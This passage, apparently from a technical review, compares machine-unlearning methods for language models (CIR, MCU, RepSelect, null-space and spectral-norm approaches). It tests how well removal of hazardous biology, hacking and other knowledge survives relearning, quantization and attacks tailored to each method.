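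Removing random or middle directions had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the top directions are special, at least on cyber. The biology result is harder to judge, because the held-out fifth contains only about 29 questions and other small changes moved the score by more than three points. Removing two directions instead of eight gave 36.7% accuracy after relearning, worse than without MCU, and removing four gave 24.3%.

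Principal components may not be necessary for durable unlearning. Xiao and colleagues also combined CIR with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each step at slightly perturbed weights to find changes that survive small perturbations. With MLP Breaking, this combination scored 28.5% on cyber after relearning, better than MCU's 31.6%, but MCU did better on biology (26.4% against 31.4%) and on the dates of historical events (30.9% against 36.9%).

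### RepSelect

RepSelect first trains a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one epoch, to bring out behaviour that the model normally suppresses. With the adapter active, it sums the gradient over the whole forget set without changing the model. It then weakens the 512 strongest singular directions of each feed-forward matrix's gradient, updates the weights in a single step and discards the adapter.

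This damping multiplies the part of the gradient along direction i by λ_min/λᵢ, where λᵢ is that direction's singular value and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. RepSelect does this once for the input directions and once for the output directions. The table shows an example for a small gradient with singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, where the top three directions are damped and λ_min is therefore 2.

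| Treatment | Resulting strengths | Energy in the first direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 75% |
| Remove the top two | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0% |
| Damp on one side | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 31% |
| Damp on both sides | 0.5, 1, 2, 1 | 4% |
| Make all strengths equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% |

Damping on one side makes the top strengths equal, and damping on both sides reverses their order. In Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect put about 6% of its update's analysed energy in the top 50 activation components, compared with 33–41% for four other methods, so the filter moves the update away from those components as intended.

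Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five baselines on three models and five datasets, which cover hazardous biology, hacking, facts about real people, animal abuse and sycophancy. Each method had 30 tuning trials and had to stop before the KL divergence between the edited and original models' predictions on Wikipedia text exceeded 0.01. After ten epochs of relearning on separate data, RepSelect's drop in the probability of the unwanted answer was 4 to 40 times as large as the best baseline's in all 15 pairs of model and dataset, with a median of 10.

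This ratio depends on both how much a method removes within the disruption limit and how much of that removal lasts. The results below show the two separately for Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology, as the probability of the correct answer in percent.

| Model | No attack | Relearning, related facts | Rounding to 4 bits | Rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 16.8 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
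| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Before relearning, RepSelect had lowered the probability by 14.0 points and NPO by 2.3, a ratio of 6.1. After relearning, the differences from the original model were 13.0 and 2.0 points, a ratio of 6.5. RepSelect therefore had nearly all of its advantage before relearning began. The results on this dataset are much better evidence that low-variance edits are precise than that they are durable.

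The animal-abuse data provide a better test of durability, because several baselines matched RepSelect there before relearning and lost almost all of their effect afterwards. RepSelect's lasting effect was also small. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the probability of harmful replies from 15.6% to 12.8%, but relearning raised it to 17.8%, above the original 15.6%. The same fine-tuning also makes the original model more harmful, so some of the unlearning survived, but too little to be of much use to a developer who releases the weights.

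Sondej and Yang had anticipated that a method that avoids common directions might have difficulty changing tendencies. A fact involves fairly rare directions, but a tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on directions that are common in all kinds of text, so the method might avoid the directions it needs to change.

When Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit on disruption for RepSelect from 0.003 to 0.3, the probability after relearning fell steadily from 7.7% to 0.5%, without the sharp limit on disruption that Sondej and Yang found for CIR. At the loosest setting, the model's MMLU score fell from 71% to 49%, so some of the gain came from damaging the model as a whole.

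### Rounding and targeted attacks

Developers often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. This can accidentally undo unlearning if the original and unlearned weights round to the same values. Rounding to 4 bits left RepSelect's probability at 1.9% and reduced the difference between NPO and the original model from 2.3 points to 0.7, though an effect this small is hard to measure reliably.

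The variance of the data along an edited direction doesn't affect how a weight is rounded, so this result reflects the size and pattern of the change. Edits in weak directions should have an advantage because they must be larger to have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues leave quantization tests of MCU to future work.

Sondej and colleagues also designed two attacks tailored to RepSelect's mechanism. In the first, the attacker damps the strong directions of each relearning step, as RepSelect does. On hazardous biology, this raised the probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.3%. In the second, the attacker trains only outside the top 512 directions, with steps 1, 3 or 10 times the usual size. The probability then reached at most 2.7%, compared with 3.8% for ordinary fine-tuning.

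Larger steps didn't recover more facts, and the largest destroyed the model. If the edits lasted only because relearning is slow in weak directions, as the rate law implies, larger steps should have sped it up. The results fit better with Xiao and colleagues' other explanation, that different facts pull the weak directions in different ways, so relearning some facts doesn't restore the rest.

Sondej and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attack can interfere with an edit that avoids the top k directions. If the attacker's update is proportional to the forget-set gradient, the share of the update that can overlap with the edit is the share of the gradient's energy outside the top k. The guarantee is therefore strong only when the gradient is concentrated in those k directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, about two thirds of the relearning update's analysed energy was outside the top 50 activation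 components, so avoiding 50 directions would guarantee little. RepSelect damps 512 directions but doesn't remove them entirely.

### Why RepSelect now uses the retain set

In their main experiments, Sondej and colleagues took the strong directions from the forget set and divided by their singular values. They now recommend taking these directions from the gradient on the retain set and dividing by the squares of the singular values, for the same reason that ROME's formula for the least disruptive edit of a fact includes C⁻¹.

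Let Σₐ and Σ_g be the covariance matrices of the input activations and the output gradients on the retain set, and let G be the forget-set gradient. For a given effect on the retain loss, the update that removes the most is proportional to

Σ_g⁻¹ G Σₐ⁻¹

For a single token with activation k and output gradient g, this is (Σ_g⁻¹g)(Σₐ⁻¹k)ᵀ. The second factor matches ROME's C⁻¹k, except that Σₐ is computed from the retain set and C from Wikipedia text. The first factor has no counterpart in ROME, which weights all changes in a layer's output equally, whereas here a change gets more weight if the retain loss is sensitive to it.

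A covariance matrix contains variances, but a singular value of the retain-set gradient behaves like a standard deviation, so one has to square it. Suppose the forget set's gradient is equally strong along two input directions, while the retain set's singular values are 1 and 3. Damping based on the forget set treats both directions alike, but the recommended version divides the update along the second direction by nine times as much as along the first, because changes there would do more damage.

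In tests without the LoRA adapter, this version beat the squared forget-set version on real people, animal abuse and sycophancy for all three models. For example, on real people with Qwen3.5-9B, the probability after relearning was 23.8%, compared with 37.5% for the squared forget-set version. On the two hazardous-knowledge datasets, the versions were within 0.8 points of each other. Using the retain set without squaring tended to do worse than using the forget set, so the two changes need to be combined.

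The estimate is rough because it uses one list of singular values to represent the variances on both the input and output sides. It can be accurate for both only if the two sets of variances fall off in the same way.

### Protecting the retain set, or treating all directions equally

Null-space methods protect the retain set more strictly, by blocking changes along the main directions of its activations. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a LoRA update of the form BAP, where P removes those directions. It trains the adapter to give a safe reply instead of the unwanted one, and adds a loss that preserves answers on the retain set.

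In the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, this lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. The projection seems to account for a modest part of this precision. On questions about invented authors, removing the projection lowered a score for retained answers from 0.96 to 0.90, whereas removing the loss on the retain set lowered the score to 0.30. Ju and colleagues tested whether translated prompts and jailbreaks bring the knowledge back, but not whether fine-tuning does.

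*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) inserts an extra matrix after selected feed-forward blocks and leaves the original weights unchanged. The matrix starts as the identity and can change only in directions where the squared retain-set activations sum to less than a threshold γ. The total change in the retain set's outputs is then at most √γ times the size of the edit. Anyone who has the weights can delete the extra matrix and restore the original model, unless the developer first multiplies it into the preceding matrix. The design therefore suits a developer who keeps control of the model better than one who publishes it.

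If edits are fragile because they lie in directions where the relearning data vary strongly, null-space edits should survive fine-tuning on text like the retain set. They may not survive fine-tuning on related hazardous facts, because the projection doesn't keep them out of directions where only the forget set varies strongly. AlphaEdit is a partial precedent, and overall its edits lasted no longer than MEMIT's.

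Choi and colleagues use spectral-norm updates for unlearning. Like Muon's steps, these updates make every direction equally strong, so they protect no direction in particular. Equal strength raises the forget-set loss fastest under a limit on the step's largest singular value. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the top 50 directions hold 1.2% of such a step's energy.

If concentration causes fragility, spectral-norm unlearning should last longer than plain gradient ascent but be less precise than RepSelect, because it doesn't weaken the shared directions below the others. It also enlarges the gradient's weakest directions, which depend partly on the batch. In RepSelect's ablations, damping on one side, which equalises the top 512 strengths, did better than no damping but worse than damping on both sides. This is only a rough test of spectral-norm unlearning, because RepSelect leaves the remaining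 directions at their natural strength.

### How widely these results apply

CIR has the best independent support, since Xiao and colleagues found that it helped with two losses and on three datasets. However, they used question sets and one loss from CIR's developers. The results for RepSelect and MCU come from the groups that developed them. The relearning tests of all three methods covered only models with about 8 to 16 billion parameters, and larger models might store the same facts differently.

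Xiao and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Adding MCU to CIR lowered post-relearning accuracy on hazardous biology from 33.3% to 28.1% in Gemma and from 35.5% to 26.1% in Qwen. But some of MCU's improvements were already present before relearning. On historical dates in Qwen, for example, MCU lowered accuracy by about ten points both before and after, so it removed more knowledge without making the removal noticeably more durable.

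The attacks were also small. The attack on RepSelect trained the model for ten epochs on a few hundred texts, with a learning rate chosen so that recovery levelled off by the end. The attacks on CIR and MCU ran for up to 100 epochs on similar amounts of data. An attacker could use far more text, including text that states the removed facts. No unlearning method can stop a model from learning a fact again, so the realistic aim is to make recovery take as much training as learning the fact for the first time.

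### Direction or distance

Low-variance edits might last because of their direction or because they move the weights further. MCU's matched comparison can't distinguish these explanations because the MCU checkpoints had trained for more steps. The experiment with separate bands couldn't distinguish them either.

The optimizer also affects how much of an edit remains after relearning. An edit along a direction with variance 1 must be ten times as long as one along a direction with variance 100 to have the same mean squared effect on a layer's outputs. The table shows a calculation of how much of each of these edits remains after relearning, either by gradient descent with t = 0.05 or by fixed-size steps that add up to a distance of 0.1. The fixed-size steps are a crude model of Adam.

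| Variance along the edit | Length of the edit | Left after gradient descent | Left after fixed-size steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.7% | 90% |

The edits in the first two rows have equal effects, but the low-variance edit lasts longer under both kinds of relearning. Under gradient descent it lasts longer because of its direction, and under fixed-size steps because of its length. Only the third row separates these two explanations, and the developers of these methods haven't reported that experiment.

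Such an experiment could split one forget-set gradient into bands, from the strongest directions to the weakest, and scale the edit in each band to several lengths. After relearning with both gradient descent and Adam, one would measure the fraction of each edit that relearning had reversed:

−⟨R, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here E is the edit, R is the relearning update minus the update that the same fine-tuning produces in the original model, and ⟨R, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This measure works even for edits too short to change the model's answers, so edits in the strong bands wouldn't have to be enlarged until they broke the model. If an edit's direction determines how much of it survives, strong-band edits should disappear faster than weak-band edits of the same length. If distance does, edits of the same length should survive equally well in every band, and a larger share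 of longer edits should remain.
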